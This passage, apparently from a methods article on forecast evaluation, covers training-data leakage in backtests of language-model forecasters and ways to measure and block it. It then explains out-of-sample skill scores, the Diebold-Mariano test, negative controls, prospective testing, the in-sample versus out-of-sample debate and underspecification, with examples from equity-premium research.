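The gain also depends on how surprising the event was. With an honest forecast of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.01, so even perfect recall could have gained no more than that. With an honest forecast of 0.1, the loss would have been 0.81, and half recall would have removed 0.61 of it. A few well-reported surprises can distort a backtest more than many leaked but predictable outcomes, so the percentage of contaminated questions is a poor measure of the distortion.

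To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a Qwen model further on 95 million tokens (word fragments) of text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. One copy was trained on reports that stated the real outcomes, and the other on the same reports with the outcomes removed. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64. A single report lowered the first copy's loss by about 0.01 relative to the second, and 64 reports lowered it by 0.063. On questions without reports, the two copies' losses did not differ significantly.

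At 64 reports, the gain rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicts this rise, but the gain was smaller than predicted on the hardest questions, where the model used less of what it had read. A single value of $w$ for all questions is therefore only an approximation. The formula also does not account for leaked text that misleads the model.

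### Measuring leakage with an outside reference

The scores alone do not determine the honest loss, so estimating it requires other information. Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to supply it.

One way to estimate leakage is to compare a model's loss on events just before and just after its training cutoff. Forecasting skill should change gradually over time, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff. If the loss jumps from 0.12 to 0.17 at the cutoff, the method attributes the 0.05 difference to leakage. Economists call this method regression discontinuity. It requires the correct cutoff date and assumes that forecasting skill does not itself jump there. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, so extending the estimate to older events requires a further assumption about what the loss on those events would be without leakage.

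The other way uses a control model whose training text ended before any of the test events. Suppose the tested model's loss rises from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.17 to 0.21 on the same questions. The control can't have memorised any of the outcomes, so its rise of 0.04 reflects ordinary changes such as stale knowledge or harder questions. The remaining 0.06 is the estimated leakage, and the tested model's corrected loss before the cutoff is 0.16. In this method, known as difference-in-differences, the two models need not be equally good, but without leakage their losses must change by the same amount, which is a demanding condition. A control that is weak or badly out of date may do about equally poorly in both periods, and the method then counts the tested model's advantage from more recent knowledge as leakage.

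The jump method found the right date on the copies with planted leaks. At the planted cutoff, loss jumped by 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and by 0.012 for the clean copy. But the true average gain per question was only 0.024. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", which taught the model to answer "no" too often. This did little harm before the cutoff but made its later forecasts worse, so the jump combined that harm with the gain from the leak. In ordinary training, the jump may also be too small, because little has been written about the last events before a cutoff when developers collect the text.

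The estimators found much less leakage in real models than the simple check had suggested:

- **Jumps at the cutoff.** DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had no significant jump at their own cutoffs, relative to two models with later cutoffs.
- **Comparison with a control.** Five models, including Qwen3.5-35B, had seemed to leak on the simple check. With GPT-5 as the control, none had significant leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as Qwen's control, the estimate rose to 0.055, which shows what a poor control can do.
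- **GPT-5.5 against live forecasts.** ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models made before the events happened. Compared with such forecasts from GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124.
- **Programming problems.** On dated coding tasks, where earlier work had documented contamination, the success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped by about 9 percentage points at their own cutoffs and did not change significantly at other models' cutoffs.

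The null results do not rule out contamination. The tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.11 or larger, so they might well have missed a leak like the planted one, which produced a jump of 0.052. The GPT-5.5 result is based on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same method gave jumps of up to 0.048 at dates when no cutoff occurred. The GPT-5.5 result is therefore good evidence of some contamination but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

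### Asking before the answer exists

The surest remedy is to collect forecasts before the events happen. ForecastBench releases new sets of questions every two weeks, drawn from four forecasting platforms and five data sources, and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Because the events have not yet happened, their outcomes cannot appear in the training text or on web pages, and nobody can write the questions with hindsight. Testing a newer model on ForecastBench's resolved questions is a backtest and loses this protection.

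A live test can't be scored until the events happen, so it favours short-range questions. It can also reward copying. ForecastBench compares models with the human crowd, and a system that looks up the current market price can match the crowd without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues recommend openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much it improves on that forecast. They also found that the questions covered a narrow range, since 3,220 of the 6,402 they counted came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates.

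Researchers who can't wait for future events can use events between the model's cutoff and today, leaving a margin of a few months in case the stated cutoff is wrong. That period is getting shorter because developers are releasing models sooner after their cutoffs. If the system searches the web, researchers also need an archive of pages saved before the events.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

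Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models, one for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date when a crawler had saved them, so no later text could get in. Teaching the models to follow instructions was harder because modern language models write much of the usual training material, which could include later facts. The researchers therefore limited each example to words from a page of the right year and a short list of connecting words.

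They then had the models rate 61,290 news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. When each model rated headlines from the year after its cutoff, a trading strategy based on the ratings had an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.20. When the latest model rated all the headlines, including those from years it had already read about, the ratio was 3.65. Look-ahead raised the ratio by only about 14%, probably because most of the useful signal was in the headlines. Another series of dated models, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain, but its forecasts were poor throughout.

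These models have 1.3 billion parameters, and each took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. They match other models of their size but are far weaker than the leading ones. A dated model can be backtested cleanly, but the result doesn't show how much of GPT-5.5's score comes from memory.

### Telling a model to ignore what came later

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave this instruction to nine models on 477 Metaculus questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and the rest after them. It closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two groups. It closed 91% for business questions but 33% for geopolitical ones, perhaps because elections and wars get more coverage and knowledge of them is harder to suppress.

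This gap also comes from comparing scores before and after a cutoff, so it includes the effect of recency as well as leakage. Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were simply harder and found that they were not, at least for people, whose early forecasts had a Brier loss of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones.

Their best evidence comes from questions that resolved in the last three months of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek's loss on these questions was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. With GPT-5.1 as the control, the estimated leak is about 0.09 despite the instruction. Some of that may instead come from DeepSeek's more recent legitimate knowledge of late 2024.

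Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. Models trained to reason at length had a larger remaining gap than the other models (0.086 versus 0.064), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention later events.

Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that asking a model to recall relevant knowledge before it answers worked better than a plain instruction or step-by-step reasoning. The paper did not compare the results with those of a model that had never read about the events.

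### Checking each claim

TimeSPEC, which Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, introduced, checks the model's reasons one at a time:

1. The model searches the web with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A supervising model breaks the reasons into single factual claims and looks up when each became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes new reasons, which the supervisor checks too.
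4. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

The researchers measure leakage by estimating how much each claim moves the forecast, averaged over the orders in which the claims could be added. The leaked share is the proportion of the claims' total influence that comes from those made public after the question's date. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-35B on 1,942 questions from before its training cutoff and 827 from after it.

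| Method | Leaked share, before cutoff | Brier loss, before cutoff | Leaked share, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 5.2% | 0.195 | 0.6% |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 | 0.5% |
| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 0.146 | 16.7% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 | 3.7% |

The last column separates the two sources of leakage. The model can't remember outcomes from after its cutoff, so nearly all of the 16.7% must come from the search results. TimeSPEC removes most of this leakage, and two other models show the same pattern.

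The weakness of this approach is that it measures only what the model writes down. The model may still have memorised the outcome it is forecasting, and Li and colleagues' results show that memory can improve a forecast without appearing in the reasoning. Zhang, Chen and Stadie acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge but does not remove it.

In a test on share prices, Qwen had to rank five companies at a time by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, as if it were 1 December 2019, before anyone could have known about the pandemic. On a scale where random rankings average 0.5 and perfect ones score 1, the model scored 0.704 with only the date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. The researchers regard the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved at the time. It could equally reflect some memory of the pandemic, since 12% of the influence still came from leaked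 claims. On Supreme Court cases, where most of the useful evidence is old, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share from 11.7% to 5.9% and left the score almost unchanged.

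## From a held-out score to a claim about real patterns

To claim that a model will predict later periods, or that it has found the process behind the data, a researcher needs more than a held-out score from a split without leaks. The score also has to beat a simple baseline by more than chance would explain. The same procedure should find no pattern in data that has none, and the model should keep predicting well on events that happen after it is finished.

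### Beating a baseline

Forecasters measure skill by comparing a model's mean squared error with that of a baseline on the same test rows:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

If the baseline is the average of all outcomes known before each forecast, the result is the out-of-sample R²:

$$R^2_{\text{OOS}}=1-\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y_{t-1})^2}.$$

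Here $\bar y_{t-1}$ is the average outcome up to the previous date. The value is positive when the model's forecasts were more accurate than that average and negative when they were less accurate.

The baseline matters a great deal when the data drift. For the series with yearly averages of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 and noise of variance 1, a model trained on the first four years predicts 16 for the whole fifth year, so its expected squared error is 5.

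| Baseline | Its squared error | Skill of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the fifth year itself | 1 | −4.00 |
| Average of the fourth year | 5 | 0 |
| Last single value of the fourth year | 6 | 0.17 |
| Average of all four earlier years | 26 | 0.81 |

The ordinary R² on a test set uses the baseline in the top row, which no forecaster could have known. The high score of 0.81 in the bottom row only reflects that the series was rising. The model has no skill against the fourth year's average, because that average is all it learned. The fairest comparison is with the best simple forecast someone could have made at the time.

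Research on stock returns shows how much a baseline can change a literature's conclusions. For decades, finance researchers reported that dividends, interest rates and other variables predicted the equity premium, which is the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) tested these variables on yearly data going back as far as 1872. For each year, they fitted a regression to the earlier years only, used it to predict that year's premium, and compared its error with the error from using the past average as the forecast. The forecasts for each variable began 20 years after its data did.

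Twelve models were not significant even in-sample over the full period. The table gives R², adjusted for the number of inputs, for the five that were.

| Input | In-sample | Out-of-sample | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' book value relative to market value | 3.2% | −1.7% | −29.3% |
| Investment relative to capital | 6.6% | −1.8% | −18.0% |
| Net share issues relative to market value | 8.2% | −5.1% | −8.6% |
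| Share issues as a part of all new financing | 9.2% | 2.0% | −15.3% |
| All inputs together | 13.8% | −139.0% | not given |

The regression on all the inputs fit the past data best but made the worst predictions. It had more than a dozen inputs but only 20 years of data at its first forecast, so it had too many inputs for its data, like the regression on 90 noise inputs. Its root mean squared error was about six percentage points a year larger than that of the past average. Only one of the five beat the past average by a significant margin, and it did so because of the oil shock years, 1973 to 1975.

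A sixth variable, Lettau and Ludvigson's measure of how far consumption is out of line with wealth and income, had a much higher out-of-sample R² of 16.8%, but the coefficients used to construct it were estimated on the whole sample. When Welch and Goyal estimated those coefficients from the data available at each date, the R² fell to −4.3%. The regression used only past rows in both cases, so the difference came entirely from later data in the input.

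A later update, *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024), examined 29 variables from 26 newer papers with data to the end of 2021. More than a third were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the rest predicted poorly out-of-sample, though a few held up. A summary of an earlier draft, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* (Welch, Goyal and Zafirov), lists 54 results for different variables and periods. Of the 15 that were significant in-sample at the 10% level, seven had a positive out-of-sample R². One of the seven was for investment relative to capital on quarterly data, a variable that had failed on yearly data in the original study.

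A negative out-of-sample R² doesn't prove that a relation is absent, though. The baseline only has to estimate an average, while the regression also has to estimate a slope. With $t$ past rows, the error in the slope adds about $1/t$ of the outcome's variance to the forecast error. Guo and Wachter (2026), in *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios*, derive the resulting rule:

$$E[R^2_{\text{OOS}}]\approx R^2_{\text{true}}-\frac{1}{t}.$$

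The true monthly R² of a typical stock predictor is estimated at about 0.14%. With 500 months of past data, the penalty for estimation error is 0.20%, so a real relation of that size has an expected held-out score of −0.06%. The expected score would reach zero only with about 714 months, or 60 years, of past data.

Restricting the regression can reduce the penalty. Campbell and Thompson argue in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample* that most variables with real in-sample power beat the past average once the forecasts obey sensible restrictions, such as never predicting a negative premium. Guo and Wachter found nearly the same improvement from the opposite restriction, which has no economic justification. The gain therefore seems to come from steadier estimates, as with ridge regression, and is weak evidence for the economic theory behind the restriction.

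### Allowing for chance

A model can beat a baseline on one set of test rows by luck. The usual test for forecasts comes from Diebold and Mariano, who published it in 1995. For each test date, the analyst subtracts the model's loss from the baseline's to get a difference $d_t$, and then divides the average difference by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{V/n}},\qquad V=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k.$$

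Here $n$ is the number of test dates, $h$ is how many steps ahead the forecasts reach, $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ steps apart. The formula includes the covariances because forecasts made on neighbouring dates partly cover the same future, so their errors tend to be correlated. In large samples, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to arise by chance.

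Suppose a model forecasts two days ahead on 200 days. Its squared error is lower than the baseline's by 0.15 on average, and the daily differences have a variance of 1. If the differences were independent, the ratio of the average difference to its standard error would be 0.15/0.071, or 2.12, with a p-value of 0.03. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.4, the long-run variance $V$ is 1.8 and the ratio drops to 1.58, with a p-value of 0.11, so the same average improvement is much weaker evidence that the model beats the baseline.

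The formula can fail with long horizons and few dates, because $V$ is then a sum of many poorly estimated covariances. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that the estimate is often negative, which is impossible for a variance and leaves the test without a result. Other estimators of $V$ are always positive.

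The bell curve can also fail when the model contains the baseline as a special case, as a regression with one input contains the plain average. If the input is useless, the two forecasts become identical as the data grow, so both the average difference and its variance go to zero. Econometricians have derived other thresholds for this case, but these are reliable only in large samples. Welch and Goyal had small samples, inputs with strong serial dependence, and some tests on overlapping five-year periods, so they found their thresholds by simulation. They generated 10,000 artificial histories in which the premium was unpredictable and measured how large the statistic became by chance.

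A similar problem affects the intervals people put around cross-validation scores. Many take the standard deviation of the five fold scores, divide by √5 and multiply by 1.96 to get a 95% interval. According to Roth, such intervals can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should in simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani. The fold scores are not independent, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their rows.

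To measure the effect on real datasets, Roth withheld half the rows of each one, computed the interval by cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether it contained the AUC on the withheld rows. The nominal 95% intervals contained that AUC only 55% of the time.

That figure exaggerates the fault, because the AUC from the withheld half is noisy too. If the five folds were independent, the interval would contain the true AUC about 88% of the time, since five scores are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the reference value is about as noisy as the cross-validation average, coverage falls to about 76%. The shared training rows can therefore explain at most the remaining drop to 55%. Skipping the division by √5 raised the coverage in Roth's data to about 87%, so an analyst who wants a quick interval should still use the plain standard deviation of the fold scores.

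Intervals of this kind do not account for a change in conditions. The Diebold-Mariano statistic accounts only for chance variation within the test period, so an analyst who tests a model on one calm summer learns little about how it will perform in winter.

### Running the procedure where there is nothing to find

In a negative control, the researcher applies the whole procedure to data in which it should fail. The simplest way is to shuffle the outcomes across rows, which breaks any link with the inputs, and then repeat every step, including the hyperparameter search. Doing this 99 times gives 99 scores that chance and the procedure's biases can produce. If the score on the real data is higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/100.

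The best of 100 guessers can look skilled by getting 54% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right. Repeating the search for the best guesser on shuffled outcomes shows that luck explains this score, since the best score there is also about 54%.

Shuffling the outcomes can't detect every fault. If someone filled in a column after the event, shuffling breaks the link between that column and the outcomes, so the control gives a chance score and the leak goes unnoticed. Shuffling also removes the similarity between the outcomes of neighbouring rows, so a model that copies the nearest training day will do badly on shuffled outcomes even if it scored 0.99 on a random split of the real series.

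The control must keep the serial dependence to detect that leak. The analyst can shift the whole outcome series by a random number of months, wrapping the end around to the beginning, or use a simulated random walk. The nearest-date model had an R² of 0.99 on a random split of such a walk, so the analyst can reject the split without any real data. Welch and Goyal's artificial histories also preserve each input's persistence and the link between its shocks and those of the premium.

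Real series that are unpredictable in theory can also serve as controls, as Roth's currency prices did. They are less certain controls than simulated series, because a market may turn out to be slightly predictable.

A control can also measure how much a score varies by chance. Roth ran the same correct procedure twice with different random seeds. A random forest's AUC had a typical standard deviation of 0.0027, and in 10.4% of cases the new seed changed which algorithm looked better. A 0.002 advantage for one method over another is therefore weak evidence unless it holds over many seeds.

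### Predicting what has not happened yet

Backtests evaluate a model on a past that the researcher already knows. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), a study of forecasts of how much share prices fluctuate, calls them "pseudo-OOS tests" and acknowledges that researchers can still run many of them and report the best. A stronger test is to finish and record the model, then evaluate it on data that arrive afterwards.

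The researcher has to fix the entire procedure in advance by writing down the code, the data sources, the baseline, the score, the date when the test ends and the rule for refitting. They can refit the model each month on new data if the recorded rule includes this, but changing an input after three bad months breaks the procedure, and the test has to start again.

The main drawback is the time needed to collect enough cases. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the test needs about $(2.8\,s/\delta)^2$ independent cases, where $\delta$ is the average gain over the baseline and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences in loss. With a gain of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 1, that is about 350 cases, or about 630 with the correlated differences in the example above. A daily forecast can supply that many in a year or two. For a stock predictor with a true monthly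 R² of 0.14%, even a direct test of the relation needs about 2.8²/0.0014 = 5,600 months, or 467 years.

Some fields can shorten the wait by forecasting many separate events at once, as ForecastBench does for language models. Stock-market researchers have only one market history per country, so they rely on the years that accumulate after each paper. Much of the data in the update by Goyal and colleagues dates from after the original studies, but the update is a weaker test than a frozen forecast because its samples also include the original periods and the researchers chose their methods after seeing the data.

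### The case against out-of-sample tests

Many econometricians think the emphasis on held-out data is misplaced. Inoue and Kilian (2002) set out the argument most fully in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*. They ask whether an input is related to a later outcome at all, which is a different question from which model forecasts better.

Adding useless inputs to a model always improves its fit to the training data, but a standard significance test already allows for this overfitting. The F-test measures how much a group of inputs improves the fit, and the improvement must be larger to count as significant when there are more inputs. If a researcher tests one model chosen beforehand, an in-sample test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the same rate as an out-of-sample test at that level.

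False alarms become more common when researchers try many inputs and report the best. Held-out data don't automatically prevent this, because a researcher who has seen how the model did on the "unseen" years can try another input. Several researchers can produce the same bias without intending to if journals publish only significant results. Correcting for the number of trials fixes the problem in both in-sample and out-of-sample tests.

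If two tests have the same false alarm rate, the better one is more likely to detect a real relation, and splitting the data makes detection less likely. For an input whose true correlation with the outcome is 0.2, a test on 200 independent rows detects the relation about 82% of the time, but a test on only the last 100 detects it about 53% of the time. In Inoue and Kilian's simulations without a search over inputs, in-sample tests had higher power than out-of-sample tests at every setting. With a search, a one-sided in-sample test still had the highest power at every setting, but whether the F-test had higher power than backtests that refit at each date depended on the setting.

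They also reject the common argument that held-out data protect against relations that change over time. If a relation holds for only part of the record, an in-sample test will find it with enough data, while an out-of-sample test may miss it if the relation ended before the test period. They admit one exception, a relation that reverses sign exactly halfway through the record, so that the two halves cancel in-sample.

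Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, makes a related complaint about how his own test is used. He and Mariano designed it to compare forecasts, whatever their origin, but economists later used it to compare models through backtests. He argues that simpler and more compelling full-sample comparisons exist for that purpose.

Welch and Goyal reply that this analysis assumes a stable and correctly specified relation, which is what is in doubt. They use the out-of-sample score to check models that have already passed in-sample, much like a check for correlated errors. The relevant power is then the chance that a stable relation passes the second test given that it has passed the first. This power was 67% to 85% in their simulations for the four single inputs in the table, but only one of the four passed. If the tests were independent, four stable relations would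 have about a 4% chance of producing at most one pass. The true figure is probably higher, because all four inputs predict the same returns and the tests are therefore not independent.

The timing of the failures is better evidence. Models that fail for lack of data should forecast badly early, when there are few past years to learn from, and improve later. These models instead forecast well before the oil shock and poorly in the decades after it.

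Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, respond to the argument about searching by pointing out that useless inputs, as in the noise regression, lower the error in-sample but raise it on new outcomes. A model with useless inputs therefore needs more luck to win out-of-sample. With noise of variance 1, one four-input model has a 5% chance of beating the true model by at least 9.49 in-sample. To have the same chance out-of-sample, a researcher would have to try all 4,845 combinations of four inputs from a list of 20.

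That protection shrinks when the models are small, and it partly disappears with tests that compensate larger models for their complexity. A researcher can also search over the split date. Hansen and Timmermann found that, in simple regressions, choosing the most favourable date could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to over 20%.

Inoue and Kilian's case for in-sample tests is stronger when the question is whether a stable relation exists, theory supplies a short list of inputs, and data are scarce. An economist with 60 yearly observations and one hypothesis loses a good deal of statistical power by setting half the data aside. Held-out data are preferable when nobody knows how many models were tried before the published one, or when the aim is to forecast.

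Inoue and Kilian's argument also does not cover most machine learning, because their correction for searching across models assumes linear regressions built from a fixed list of inputs. They note that the correction is infeasible for nonlinear models, since there are infinitely many to search. There is no standard F-test for a random forest that reproduces its training outcomes almost exactly, so the analyst has little choice but to hold data out.

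Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, partly because each is a check on the other. A good out-of-sample score is more likely to be luck if the same model fits poorly in-sample. The draft list by Welch and colleagues contains a few such cases, including a variable with an out-of-sample R² of 0.74% that was not significant in-sample. A prospective test avoids the argument about searching, since nobody can select a model for its success on events that have not happened.

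### Why a correct forecast does not identify the process

A model can pass all of these tests and still describe the wrong mechanism. Suppose pollen causes asthma emergencies and also makes people buy allergy tablets. Pollen is scaled to have variance 1, emergencies equal pollen plus noise of variance 1, and tablet sales equal pollen plus independent noise of variance 0.25. A regression of emergencies on sales has a slope of 0.8 and an R² of 0.40, compared with an R² of 0.50 for a regression on pollen itself.

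The forecasts work next month and next year, on frozen code, as long as pollen drives both series. Then a pharmacy chain cuts its prices and sales rise by one unit. The model predicts 0.8 more emergencies, but none occur. Forward testing before the discount could not have exposed the problem, because sales and pollen had always moved together. A researcher could detect it by changing sales deliberately, for example with discounts in randomly chosen weeks, and checking whether emergencies follow.

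Several models can predict equally well but disagree about cases outside the record, which machine learning researchers call underspecification. For example, a bank's records might come from a period when interest rates and unemployment always rose and fell by the same amount, and the default rate on its loans rose by two points whenever both rose by one.

| Model | Effect of one point on rates | Effect of one point on unemployment | Forecast if both rise one point | Forecast if only rates rise three points |
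|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | +2 | +6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | +2 | +3 |

All three models have identical scores on any test period in which the two series stay together, whether the analyst splits by date or at random. Collecting more of the same data does not help. The choice between the models may depend on something incidental, such as the fitting method, since ridge regression would give model C while the lasso penalizes all three equally. Efron's prostate data had the same problem, because random forests built on entirely different genes were almost equally accurate. The bank can look for other countries or decades in which rates and unemployment moved apart. If it finds none, its forecast for a rise in rates alone should be the whole range from 0 to 6.

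A real relation can also fail a temporal test because the world changed. Suppose an outcome equals half of an input with variance 1, plus noise with variance 0.75, so the input explains 25% of the outcome's variance. The link disappears after eight years. An analyst with ten years of monthly data fits a model on the first eight years and tests it on the last two. The model's squared error is 1.00, against 0.75 for the past average, so its out-of-sample R² is −0.33. Yet a regression on all ten years gives a slope of about 0.4 and a t-statistic near 5. The relation held for most of the record but no longer helps prediction, so a researcher who reported only one of these results would mislead the reader.

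A graph can help separate this case from a relation that never existed. Welch and Goyal plot a running total of the difference between the two squared errors, the baseline's minus the model's. In the example, the total for a rolling forecast would rise by about 0.25 a month while the link held, then start to fall by about 0.25 a month when the link ended.

Stock predictors may be a real example. Guo and Wachter built trading strategies that use each variable only to decide when to hold more or fewer shares, without forecasting the size of the return. Across 46 variables, these strategies earned significant risk-adjusted returns overall. The returns were no longer significant after each variable was published, but in the years before the original sample they were about as high as within it. Guo and Wachter conclude that investors learned of the patterns and traded on them until they disappeared.

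The earlier years matter most in that evidence, because a pattern that came only from searching the original sample should be absent there too. The fading after publication is less conclusive by itself, since the later periods are short and a weak but real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance in them.
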